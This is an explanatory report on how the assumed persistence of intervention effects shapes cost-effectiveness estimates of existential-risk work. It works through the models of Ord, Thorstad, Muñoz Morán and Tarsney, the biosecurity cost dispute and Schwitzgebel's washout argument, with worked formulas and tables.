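# Persistence of intervention effects in cost-effectiveness models of existential risk

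## What persistence means in an estimate of existential-risk work

Existential risks are risks of human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI) with goals its makers did not intend. Foundations that fund work to reduce these risks want to know how much good a given sum does, and whether it would do more against malaria or factory farming. Any such estimate assumes something about persistence, or how long the effect of the work lasts. This assumption often goes unstated, though it can change the estimate a hundredfold.

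*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report by Arvo Muñoz Morán for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses a law limiting the computing power available for AI as an example of a short-lived effect, because politicians will probably overturn it after the next election, in five years. A shield in space against asteroids might work for thousands of years. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the campaign for the law costs a billion dollars, the chance of extinction is 0.2% a year, and the law cuts that chance by a tenth while it is in force. With the same text and the same cost, the law would reduce the chance of extinction over the next fifty years by about 0.09 percentage points if it lasted five years and by about 0.91 if it lasted all fifty.

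The yearly risk, r, is the probability of extinction in a given year if humanity has survived until then (0.2% in the example). The fractional reduction, f, is the share of that risk that the project removes while it works (a tenth in the example). A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and people who compare existential-risk projects often rate them by how many basis points of risk they remove per billion dollars. The law removes either 9 or 91 basis points per billion dollars.

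Basis points measure a change in probability, though, and say nothing of what survival is worth. For that one needs an expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. Muñoz Morán writes the expected value of the future as a sum over years, in which each year's value v counts only in proportion to the chance that humanity reaches it:

(1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

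A project that lowers the risk in the first few years raises every term in the sum, because humanity must survive those years to reach any later one. The project's value is the sum with the lowered risks minus the sum with the original risks.

### Ord's simple model

The philosopher Toby Ord worked out the simplest version of this sum. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), he described it as a natural model on which the value of the work is "large, but not overwhelming". David Thorstad credits the model to both Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and builds the fullest argument on it in *High risk, low reward* (2023).

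The model counts in centuries, so for the moment r is the risk per century. Every century of human existence has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r, and extinction ends all value for good. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

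Suppose somebody now removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves all later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, a gain of fr. Survival brings the value of this century, v, plus the value of everything after it, v(1 − r)/r, and these add up to v/r. So the action is worth

fr × v/r = fv.

The gain does not depend on the level of risk, r. With r = 20% and f = 50%, the action cuts this century's risk to 10% and raises the expected value of the future from 4v to 4.5v, a gain of half a century of value. With r = 2% and the same f, the expected value rises from 49v to 49.5v, which is the same gain. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future that the removal protects, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only one v.

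That is a lot of value by ordinary standards, but far less than the astronomical figures people reach by multiplying a small change in probability by all the people who might ever live. In Thorstad's example, an action that removes a trillionth of the risk is worth a trillionth of a century of human life. Lifting several people out of poverty might well be worth more.

Thorstad's argument is aimed at people who think both that existential risk is very high this century (about 20%; Ord has put it at one in six by 2100) and that reducing it is astronomically important. In the simple model, the level of risk doesn't affect the value of reducing it by a fixed fraction. Under several changes to the model, a higher risk makes reducing it less valuable. For example, if a project removes a fixed number of percentage points instead, a reduction of p, which cannot be larger than r, is worth pv/r. A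 tenth of a percentage point is then worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when the risk is 0.2%. This matters for anyone who ranks projects in basis points per billion dollars, because the value of a basis point depends on how dangerous later centuries are.

Even if value grows over time, reducing existential risk is worth less to a pessimist, who thinks the risk is high, than to an optimist. Suppose the Nth century from now is N times as valuable as this one. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth fv/r, where v is the value of this century and r is the risk per century. A 10% cut is worth 0.5v to a pessimist who puts the risk at 20%, and 50v to an optimist who puts it at 0.2%. If value grows as N² instead, the cut is worth 4.5v and 49,950v. Faster growth makes both figures larger but widens the gap between them.

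Perhaps more surprisingly, a longer-lasting risk reduction does not help much either. Cutting the risk to zero for N centuries is worth only N × v. Permanently cutting a risk of 20% per century by a tenth, to 18%, is worth five-ninths of the value of one century. Even at 18% per century, extinction is likely to come soon, so this model leaves little future for any intervention to extend.

### The time of perils

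The result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk never changes. Many people who worry about extinction reject that assumption and accept some form of the time of perils hypothesis, in which extinction risk is high now and will fall to a low level if humanity survives the present period. Writers usually trace the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations gaining the power to destroy themselves before they had the wisdom to handle it, and some of them surviving.

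Thorstad models this as N centuries at the high risk r, followed by a much lower risk r′ for ever after. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V(safe), where V(safe) = v(1 − r′)/r′.

The left-hand term is the value gained during the perilous centuries and can never exceed v. Nearly all the gain comes from the other term, which is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. In the simple model, r cancelled because it was both the risk being reduced and the risk in every later century. Here the risk after the perilous centuries is a different and far smaller number. In the earlier example, halving a 20% risk this century gained half a century of value. If the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.1% per century, the same reduction gains about eighty centuries of value.

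The next table gives Thorstad's results for a smaller action that removes 10% of this century's risk, when the risk during the perils is 20% per century. Values are in centuries like the present one.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

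(The prose of Thorstad's draft attaches the figure of 160 to a later risk of 0.1%. The formula gives 16.)

So the hypothesis has to be true in a demanding form, in which the perils are short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% daily chance of death for one weekend with a person who faces it for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend a great deal on surviving, whereas the second will almost certainly die anyway and might better spend the money on enjoying the time left. A higher estimate of the risk strengthens the case for mitigation only up to a point, because the factor r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ in the formula rises with r until r reaches 1/N and then falls. That point is 50% if the perils last two centuries and 10% if they last ten.

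Thorstad doubts that the demanding form is true. People think the risk is high because new technology is so destructive, and future technology will presumably be even more powerful, so a steep fall in risk needs an explanation. Thorstad finds the usual explanations unconvincing. The hope that humanity will grow wiser lacks detail. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which richer societies buy more and more safety, treats consumption as the source of danger, while most pessimists blame technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids but would do little against a hostile AI. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might itself end the perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single actor able to manage the remaining risks. This is a large omission for readers interested in AI safety, and it leaves the case against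 the hypothesis incomplete.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a different objection to *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. One pointed out that even the "low" risk of 0.01% per century, if it never falls further, makes survival for ten billion years practically impossible, and thought this absurd for a large civilisation trying hard not to die. Thorstad replied that a real chance of surviving indefinitely generally requires the risk to keep falling, exponentially or faster, and quickly enough. That could happen, but someone has to explain why it would. The exchange seems to leave the burden of proof about where it was, but it shows that "low" covers an enormous range of risks and that the value of the work changes almost in proportion to the figure one chooses within it.

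### Three questions under one word

Muñoz Morán uses "persistence" for the length of time an action keeps the risk down. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, use it for how long any valuable feature of the world lasts, such as civilisation. These are different quantities, and people also confuse them with a third, which is how long it would have been before someone else did the same thing.

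The duration of risk reduction, P, is the number of years for which an intervention keeps the yearly risk below what it would otherwise have been. For the AI law, P is five. A single number is a simplification, since many effects fade instead of stopping abruptly. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord allows for fading with a curve that starts at full strength and declines, but he thinks that a single parameter for how long the effect stays at full strength before it stops may give most of the benefit. Muñoz Morán's model uses this simpler approach and lets P vary.

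The durability of the outcome is how long the world then stays in the better state, and it need not resemble P. If the law prevents a catastrophe in its third year and is gone after its fifth, the survivors and their descendants may live on for millennia. This is why Ord singles out existential catastrophes among the things we can affect now: they could happen in our time, they rule out recovery, and people could prevent them, so a brief, well-aimed effort can have value in proportion to the whole future. In the simple model, durability depends only on r. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, surviving this century brings an expected five centuries, counting this one. Christian Tarsney's model of nullifying events addresses the possibility that a later, unrelated disaster cancels the difference.

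Contingency is the degree to which the effect would not have come about anyway through someone else's action. MacAskill and colleagues break the value of an event into three factors:

change in value = significance × persistence × contingency.

Significance is the average value per unit of time of the state the event brings about, persistence is how long that state lasts, and contingency is the share of that time attributable to the event. They offer the framework as a heuristic with some formal rigor, and say that other methods may work better in other cases.

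The contingency factor is hard to estimate. Suppose a government passes a safety measure that lasts ten years, and that another government would have passed the same ten-year measure in year five. Whether the first government deserves credit for its five-year head start depends on what the other government does next.

| What the other government does | Years covered with the first measure | Years covered without it | Years gained |
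|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the job done and never acts | 0–10 | 5–15 | 0 |
| Acts in year five regardless | 0–15 | 5–15 | 5 |
| Waits for the first measure to lapse, then acts | 0–20 | 5–15 | 10 |

As a fraction of the first measure's ten years, contingency is zero, one half or one. The zero assumes that the yearly risk is constant, so that covering years 0–10 instead of 5–15 leaves the chance of surviving to year fifteen unchanged. If the risk is falling, as it would be towards the end of a time of perils, the earlier years are more dangerous and the shift does some good, but if the risk is rising, the shift does harm. A government that finds the job already done may also put its effort into another safety project, and the first government can then claim part of that project's value too.

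Ord raises the same difficulty for attempts to improve the long-term future in general. A scientific discovery benefits everyone who comes after it, but someone else would usually have made it later, so the discoverer only brings the benefit forward. Agriculture, for example, arose independently in at least five parts of the world. Ord argues that this is less of a problem for preventing an existential catastrophe, because the loss is irreversible by definition and no one could repair it later. The argument applies to survival itself, and a particular law may still be replaceable. If another legislature would have passed the AI law in year five, its early sponsors can claim only the risk it removed before then. But extinction in those five years would have left nobody for the later law to protect, so the sponsors can count the full durability of survival when they value that reduction in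 risk.

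## How the value of a risk reduction depends on how long it lasts

Ord's simple model divides time into centuries, so it cannot distinguish a law that lasts five years from one that lasts fifty. Muñoz Morán's 2023 model divides time into years, and the risk in each year can take any value. An action that reduces risk by a fraction f for P years multiplies each of the first P yearly risks by (1 − f) and leaves the rest unchanged. If the risks over the next four years are 50%, 50%, 20% and 40%, an action that halves the risk for three years changes them to 25%, 25%, 10% and 40%. The value of a year can also change over time, but extinction still ends all value.

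Muñoz Morán works through a case in which the yearly risk of extinction is 0.2229% for the next hundred years, which adds up to a one-in-five chance over the century, and 0.01% a year after that. Every year of civilisation is worth the same as the present one, and the universe ends after 10,000 years. An action that halves the risk for the first five years raises the expected value of the future from about 5,116.5 to about 5,145.2 times the value of the present year, a gain of roughly 28.6 years at present value.

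The action raises humanity's chance of surviving the five years from 98.89% to 99.44%, which multiplies the expected value of everything afterwards by about 1.0056. Of the 28.6 years the action is worth, the five protected years contribute 0.02, the rest of the dangerous century about 0.5, and the safe period after it about 28.1. So the risk reduction lasts five years, but nearly all its value depends on the durability of the outcome. The value also depends on the end date. If the universe had no end and the risk stayed at 0.01% a year, the same action would be worth about 45 years.

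### Constant risk

The effect of P is easiest to see when the risk r and the value of a year never change. Take a single protected year, the kth. Humanity reaches the start of it with probability (1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹. The action then removes fr of risk, and surviving the year is worth 1/r years, as in the simple model. Protecting year k is worth

(1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹ × fr × 1/r = f(1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹,

measured in years of present value. In other words, it is worth f times the chance that humanity is still there when the year begins. Adding up years 1 to P gives

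gain ≈ f[1 − (1 − r)ᴾ]/r.

This is an approximation because protection in earlier years slightly improves the odds of reaching year k. For small f the difference is negligible.

Muñoz Morán tabulates the value of a very small action, with f = 0.0001, for five durations and twenty combinations of risk and growth. The report calls this f "one basis point", but it is a fraction of the risk and not a change in probability. At a yearly risk of 0.2229%, it removes only about a 450th of a basis point each year. These are some of the results, in years of present value:

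| Duration P, in years | Constant risk, constant value | Time of perils, constant value | Time of perils, linear growth | Time of perils, cubic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 0.18 | 10,900 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 54,600 |
| 50 | 0.0047 | 0.088 | 9.1 | 546,000 |
| 500 | 0.030 | 0.21 | 21.5 | 1,290,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.044 | 0.31 | 33.6 | 2,020,000 |

With r = 0.2229%, the formula reproduces the whole column for constant risk and constant value. The column's unit is a year of present value, which Muñoz Morán takes to be about eight billion people with 0.85 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) each, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Even the 0.0005 at P = 5 is therefore about 3.4 million QALYs.

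Each additional year of protection adds less value than the one before, because humanity is less likely to survive long enough to benefit from it. A permanent reduction is worth f/r, or about 0.045, and protection for 311 years is worth half as much. Extending protection from 500 years to 2,000 increases its value by less than 50%.

Muñoz Morán concludes that an extra year adds much more value to an action that lasts one year than to one that lasts a hundred. That conclusion seems too strong at this level of risk, where the second year of protection is worth 99.8% as much as the first and the 101st is worth 80% as much. Over the periods that most policies could last, the value of protection is nearly proportional to its duration. Fifty years of protection are worth 9.5 times as much as five.

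### Effects that fade

Muñoz Morán's published model does not cover effects that fade gradually, but the same year-by-year argument extends to them. Suppose that the fractional reduction starts at f and shrinks by a share d every year. Protecting year k is then worth f(1 − d)ᵏ⁻¹(1 − r)ᵏ⁻¹, and the sum over all years is f/(r + d − rd), which is very nearly

gain ≈ f/(r + d).

An effect with a half-life of ten years has a d of about 6.7%. With the same f and r as before, the gain is 0.0014, the same as from about fifteen years of full-strength protection. An effect that stayed at full strength for ten years and then ended would be worth 0.0010. The formula also applies to a law that stays at full strength but has a chance d of repeal each year.

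Decay and extinction enter the formula in the same way, because a year of protection does good only if the protection still works and there are still people to protect. The faster of the two matters more. With a ten-year half-life, the effect will probably fade long before humanity goes extinct, so making the yearly risk ten times lower raises the gain by only 3%. For short-lived effects under constant risk, it is therefore far more useful to know the decay rate d than the yearly risk r.

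### Temporary danger

If risk is instead high for a century and low afterwards, as in the time of perils, the gain rises almost exactly in proportion to P, the number of years the protection lasts, until the century ends. Fifty years of protection are therefore worth about fifty times as much as one. Each protected year improves the odds of reaching the long, safe future, which is worth so much more than the dangerous century that it hardly matters whether the protected year comes early or late.

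The gain rises slowly after the perils, because cutting a risk of 0.01% a year by a ten-thousandth removes almost nothing. Extending protection from 50 years to 500 multiplies the gain by only 2.3, and much of that increase comes from the second half of the dangerous century. Each year between 500 and 2,000 adds about 0.00007, one twenty-fifth as much as a year at the start. Someone who accepts the hypothesis should therefore care a great deal whether a project's protection lasts 5 years or 50, but not very much whether it lasts 500 or 2,000.

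This changes if the danger comes back. Muñoz Morán also models "great filters", several dangerous periods separated by quieter ones. With two filters and constant value, protection that lasts up to 500 years is worth about 18% less than in the time of perils, because a second dangerous period threatens whatever the action saves. But protection that lasts 2,000 years is worth more with two filters (0.38) than in the time of perils (0.31), presumably because it is still in force when the second period begins.

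### Duration against growth

What one assumes about the growth of value makes a far larger difference than P does. With cubic growth, which other models use for expansion through space, the world is worth eight times as much after one century and 27 times as much after two. In the time of perils, replacing constant value with cubic growth multiplies the value of a five-year action by about six million. Lengthening the action from one year to 2,000, with constant value, multiplies it by about 176. (The prose of the report gives 11 million for the effect of growth, "up to 30 times" for the effect of persistence and two billion for the top of the range. None of these agrees with its table, where the largest entry is 2.47 million, for two great filters, cubic growth and P = 2,000.)

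Growth matters most when a funder compares existential-risk work with something else, such as malaria nets, because it raises the value of every project that makes survival more likely. It matters much less when the funder is choosing between two such projects. In all twenty of Muñoz Morán's combinations of risk and growth, fifty years of protection are worth between 9.5 and 10 times as much as five years. A funder with two proposals for AI laws, equally strong and equally expensive, can therefore compare how long the laws will last without predicting the future of space settlement.

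### The fifty-year hypothesis

Muñoz Morán doubts that real projects often reach the longer durations in the table, and suggests "an empirical hypothesis" that risk reductions are unlikely to last more than fifty years. One reason is that political and technological changes weaken the effects of earlier work. Another is that, given enough time, somebody else will probably do something similar. Some projects may reduce risk a lot for a short time, or a little for a long time, but projects that reduce it a lot for a long time seem to be rare.

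The likelihood that someone else will act concerns contingency rather than duration, and Muñoz Morán leaves it to future work. The other two reasons do concern duration and are plausible, but no data support them or the number fifty. The report says that persistence deserves its own study, and warns more generally that there is too little data to put much trust in the model's specific figures. An asteroid shield is a possible exception, and a self-sustaining settlement on another planet might be another, though any single project would probably do little to create one.

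A project that reduces risk for 50 years instead of 2,000 loses about nine-tenths of its value under constant risk and about seven-tenths in the time of perils. These losses are large, but they do not rule out enormous values. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* concludes in its summary that "great value requires relatively high persistence", which is hard to reconcile with the table. In the time of perils with cubic growth, a single year of protection is worth 10,900 years of the present world, even though it removes only a ten-thousandth of that year's risk.

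### A dispute over biosecurity

Some published estimates leave the duration of the risk reduction unclear. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that they greatly overstate the value of the work as a result. The main example is an estimate that Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, made for a $250 billion programme to bring health systems around the world up to international standards. They assume that it would remove 1% of the risk of extinction from biological threats, and calculate

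cost per life-year = C/(N × L × R),

where C is the $250 billion, N is the number of such extinctions to expect in a century (a small fraction of one), L is the number of life-years that extinction would cost, and R is the 1%. For L they use 10¹⁶, which is about ten billion people for a million years. They estimate N in three ways: from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, from a risk assessment of research on dangerous pathogens, and from the death tolls of past attacks and wars. They offer all three as rough guesses.

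Thorstad revises the model to include background risk, the chance that humanity dies out in some other way, and sets the total risk r at either 20% or 1% per century. The revised model also limits the 1% cut to the present century, on the grounds that people today have little control over risks in the distant future. The table gives the resulting costs per life-year.

| Basis for N | Original estimate | r = 20%, cut in every century | r = 20%, cut in this century only | r = 1%, cut in every century | r = 1%, cut in this century only |
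|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 | $0.25–0.50 | $13–50 |
| Pathogen research | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million | $30–1,500 | $3,000–150,000 |
| Past attacks and wars | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 | $18–50 | $1,800–5,000 |

(The revised upper figures in the survey row should be ten times higher, because Thorstad uses 0.005 extinctions per century where Millett and Snyder-Beattie have 0.0005. The $13 should be about $25, because the biological risk cannot exceed a total risk of 1%.)

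Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a life-year for about $100. With both changes, biosecurity costs more than that in nearly every case. Limiting the cut in risk to one century multiplies the cost per life-year by five if the risk is 20% per century, and by a hundred if it is 1%. This follows from the constant-risk formula, with centuries in place of years. A permanent cut is worth f/r and a one-century cut is worth f, so the permanent cut is worth 1/r times as much.

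However, Millett and Snyder-Beattie seem to have assumed a cut lasting one century, not a permanent one. They write that the $250 billion would buy "1 century's worth of global protection", and their N counts the extinctions of a single century. They did assume that humanity would live for a million years after escaping a biological catastrophe, but that assumption is about how long the outcome lasts. The fair comparison is therefore between the original estimate and the columns for this century only, which differ only in the length of the future that the programme protects. That future is 10,000 centuries long in the original, compared with five at a risk of 20% and a hundred at a risk of 1%, so the cost rises 2,000-fold or a hundredfold, respectively. Thorstad's criticism still applies, but mostly to how long they expect humanity to survive.

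Thorstad also objects to an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom counts 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth over the next billion years and infers that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. For humanity to have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting a billion years, existential risk must average less than about two in a million per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the pessimists' estimates for this century.

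Toby Ord replied in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Bostrom had made no mistake. Bostrom's figure requires only a small chance, perhaps one in a million, that the risk will eventually fall that far, and the action being evaluated doesn't have to cause the fall. Such low risks do occur in nature, since the nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years. Ord pointed out that if humanity has even a one-in-400 chance of lasting that long, its expected lifespan is already more than the million years in the biosecurity estimate. Ord accepted that a persistently high risk would reduce the value of the work from "overwhelming" to "large", but considered that assumption the more contentious one. Another participant asked why and called this the central disagreement, which seems right. Ord also suggested a different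 worry, that much of the expected value comes from unlikely and extremely long futures, and that people might reasonably hesitate to base their decisions on such futures.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, put rough numbers on a similar reply. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring its risk close to zero, and a 10% chance that, after escaping one danger, it would survive long enough to do so. Preventing extinction would then be a hundred times less valuable than if survival were assured, which hardly matters if 10⁵² people might one day live. The reduction matters more for the biosecurity estimate, which assumes a smaller future. The cost based on past attacks and wars would rise from $18–50 per life-year to $1,800–5,000, far above the $100 for global health. It would stay below $100 only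 if the future were much larger than ten billion people living on Earth for a million years.

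## Whether the benefit of avoiding extinction lasts

If the AI law prevents a catastrophe, the benefit could last for millions of years after the law is repealed. Two things could cancel it. Humanity could die out later for an unrelated reason, or another civilisation could have taken humanity's place if humanity had died out. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney combines both possibilities into a single rate and asks how low that rate must be for existential-risk work to do more good than public health work. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future, and the challenge is that such effects may be too hard to predict.

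### Events that cancel the difference

Tarsney considers projects that aim to put the world into a lasting better state when it would otherwise have stayed in a worse one. The value of such a project depends on four factors. Importance is how much better the better state is at any given time, and tractability is how much the project can raise the probability of that state. Persistence is how long the better state lasts, and complement persistence is how long the worse state would have lasted.

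The last two together determine how durable the outcome is. A new constitution may do badly on both, because a later government can abolish it and a later campaign might have won it anyway. Human survival does better, at least on complement persistence, because an extinct species does not recover.

An exogenous nullifying event is a later event after which it no longer matters whether the original project succeeded. Its probability does not depend on which project the donor chose. A negative one puts the world into the worse state, as when a civilisation that escaped a pandemic destroys itself in a war 50,000 years later. A positive one puts the world into the better state, as when a new intelligent species evolves on an Earth without humans.

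Tarsney writes r for the yearly rate of these events. This report uses q instead to avoid confusion with the yearly risk of extinction, since the rate also includes positive events. If q is constant, the chance that no such event has happened after t years is e^(−qt).

### Two models of the future

The comparison is between two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would yield about 10,000 QALYs, assuming roughly $3,000 per life saved and 30 QALYs per life. Tarsney calls this amount a valon. The alternative is to fund work against existential risk, such as research on new pathogens, and the model counts only its benefits after the year 3022. The expected value of that work, in valons, is

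p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n(st)] × e^(−qt) dt,

where t runs from 0, in 3022, to the end of habitable time, and n(st) is the number of stars within the distance st that settlers have covered by then. This is the cubic-growth model, because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| p, gain in the probability that civilisation exists in 3022 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | A deliberately low guess |
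| vₑ, value on Earth | 600,000 valons a year | 6 billion QALYs, roughly today's level |
| vₛ, value per settled star | 30,000 valons a year | 300 million people per star |
| s, speed of settlement | 0.1 light-years a year, from 3022 | A tenth of the speed of light |
| Stars per cubic light-year | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ within 130,000 light-years, 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ beyond | The Milky Way, then the Virgo Supercluster |
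| End of habitable time | 10¹⁴ years | The last stars burn out |

The guess for p assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise that chance by about two trillionths of a percentage point.

The steady-state model assumes that humanity never settles other stars. It drops the term for stars and ends after 500 million years, when the Sun may make Earth uninhabitable.

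Suppose q is one in 10,000 a year. After t years, settlers have reached about 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ × t³ stars, which is 92,000 stars after 10,000 years. At 30,000 valons per star, those stars are worth 0.00276 × t³ valons a year. The integral of t³e^(−qt) is 6/q⁴, or 6 × 10¹⁶, so survival until 3022 is worth about 1.66 × 10¹⁴ valons. Multiplying by p gives 3.3 valons, and Earth adds only 0.00012. The existential-risk grant does about three times as much good as the public health grant, and almost all of that good comes within 100,000 years of 3022.

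The table gives Tarsney's results, in valons, for a range of rates.

| Nullifying events per year | Cubic growth | Steady state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,200 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 449 billion | 1.2 |

(The text of the paper gives a figure about ten times higher for the last cubic entry, but the formula supports the table.)

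With cubic growth, the existential-risk grant comes out ahead if q is below 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. In the steady state, q must be below 0.000000012 a year, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney finds the cubic threshold plausible but not obvious. He finds the steady-state threshold extremely demanding, because the rate at which another intelligent species would evolve might alone exceed it. Even if nothing ever cancelled the difference, the grant would be worth only six valons in the steady state.

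In the steady state, a rate ten times lower makes the benefit last ten times longer, which multiplies its value by ten. In the cubic model, the same change multiplies the value by up to 10,000, because settlement is spreading through the galaxy and civilisation is much larger during the extra time.

Both thresholds depend on the very low value of p. Tarsney also mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could reduce extinction risk by one percentage point. That is one basis point per billion dollars, which makes p five million times larger. The grant would then save an expected 600 QALYs for each year that civilisation lasted on Earth after 3022, and would overtake public health in 17 years. Tarsney warns against taking any of these figures for p too seriously. But the range matters, because whether survival lasts for millions of years decides the comparison only if money reduces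 the risk very little.

Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object in a 2022 critique that the model assumes a thousand years of persistence before it starts to count nullifying events. Someone who doubts that anyone can predict the effects of their actions over ten years is unlikely to accept an assumption about a thousand. The objection is fair, but how much it matters depends on the source of the doubt. By definition, p already allows for later extinction before 3022. If the risk were 20% per century, a civilisation that escaped a catastrophe now would have an 11% chance of lasting those ten centuries, so p would be about a ninth of the risk removed today. This correction is small compared with the millionfold disagreement about p. It would be more serious if p were negative, for instance because research on pathogens draws attention to dangerous information.

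### Averaging over the rate

Nobody knows q, and this uncertainty favours the existential-risk grant. Suppose someone is 99% sure that q is one in 1,000 and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is one in 100,000. Their average q is still about one in 1,000, and at that rate the cubic model gives the grant almost no value. But the model gives 33,200 valons if q is one in 100,000, so the grant's expected value is about 332 valons, nearly all of it from the unlikely case in which civilisation is very stable.

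Tarsney therefore uses only minimum probabilities, chosen because anything lower would be overconfident. He assumes a probability of at least one in 1,000 that humanity will settle other stars and, given settlement, at least one in 1,000 that q is at most one in a million. Those two assumptions alone make the grant worth at least 47 valons. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that each star supports 10²⁵ happy lives, as simulated minds on computers powered by the star, raises the figure to about 160 billion.

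The 47 valons come from a chance of about 2 in 10²⁰ that the donor both makes the difference and lives in the right kind of universe, multiplied by a payoff of about 2.4 × 10²⁵ QALYs. Many people doubt that anyone should act on such odds, a worry that philosophers discuss as the problem of fanaticism. Tarsney suggests measuring the problem by finding how much probability one must ignore, from the best and worst outcomes, before the decision changes. That probability could be 10⁻¹⁸ or less, but it could be 10⁻⁸ or more for someone who thinks that p is around 10⁻⁷ and that the favourable assumptions are more likely than not.

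The averaging also assumes that, leaving aside the cases with 10²⁵ happy lives, the value of a settled star is not negative on average. Friedman and colleagues point out that a future could be just as large and full of suffering, for example if settlers took factory farming with them or created simulated minds with miserable lives. They think the good futures may still outweigh the bad ones, but that needs an argument. If the good futures do not outweigh the bad ones, preventing extinction could be harmful, however long its effect lasts.

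Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked the Effective Altruism Forum how to answer the argument that later risks shrink the expected future. One reader named Tarsney's conclusion as the standard response. *Extinction risk and longtermism* goes further and denies that the case needs tiny probabilities, because we could reasonably give a 5% or 10% chance that something, such as space settlement or a single benign world power, will secure humanity's long-term survival. This removes one source of tiny probabilities but leaves the other, which is p, the small chance that any one donor makes the difference. If p is 10⁻⁷, a 5% chance of secure survival gives odds of one in 200 million, which are poor but far better than 2 in 10²⁰.

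### Schwitzgebel's washout argument

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that nobody can justifiably believe that anything we can do now will have a non-negligible good effect more than a billion years from now. He concludes that effects that far away should carry no weight.

One version of the argument is that the risk of losing an action's good effect compounds over time. If that risk is 50% per century, the chance that the effect survives a billion years is one in 2 to the power of ten million. Schwitzgebel also considers a much more generous case, with a 1% chance that surviving the next 10,000 years almost eliminates existential risk, and then a 1% chance per million years of losing the benefit. In that case, the chance that the benefit lasts a billion years is 0.004% of the initial 1%.

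The arithmetic is right, but most of the value in Tarsney's model comes earlier. A 1% chance of washout per million years corresponds to an annual probability, q, of about one in 100 million. At that rate, the existential-risk grant is worth 449 billion valons, 99% of which arrives within about a billion years. Even a 1% chance of such stability would make the grant worth over four billion valons. In an earlier blog post, which *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) quotes and disputes, Schwitzgebel argued that humanity cannot survive a million years at an existential risk of one in 100 per century. That is also true, but that risk corresponds to a q of one in 10,000, at which the grant still comes out ahead by three to one in the cubic model.

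Schwitzgebel accepts that some present actions may do predictable good over a thousand years, and suggests that the cutoff lies somewhere between a thousand and a billion years, perhaps at ten thousand, a million or ten million. The choice of cutoff can determine which option is better. Suppose nothing cancels the difference before the cutoff and nothing counts after it. Under the cubic model, if the cutoff is 10,000 years after 3022, the grant is worth 0.14 valons, which is less than public health. If the cutoff is a million years after 3022, the grant is worth 14 million valons. The two options are worth the same if the cutoff is about 16,000 years after 3022.

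Another version of the argument holds that we cannot tell which actions are good for the distant future. Schwitzgebel imagines that humanity will almost certainly destroy itself within 10,000 years and damage the planet in the process. Suppose the planet is worth X a year with humans, X/100 with other species alone and X/200 after the damage. Over a billion years, it is then worth about 10 million X if humans die out peacefully now and about 5 million X if they carry on.

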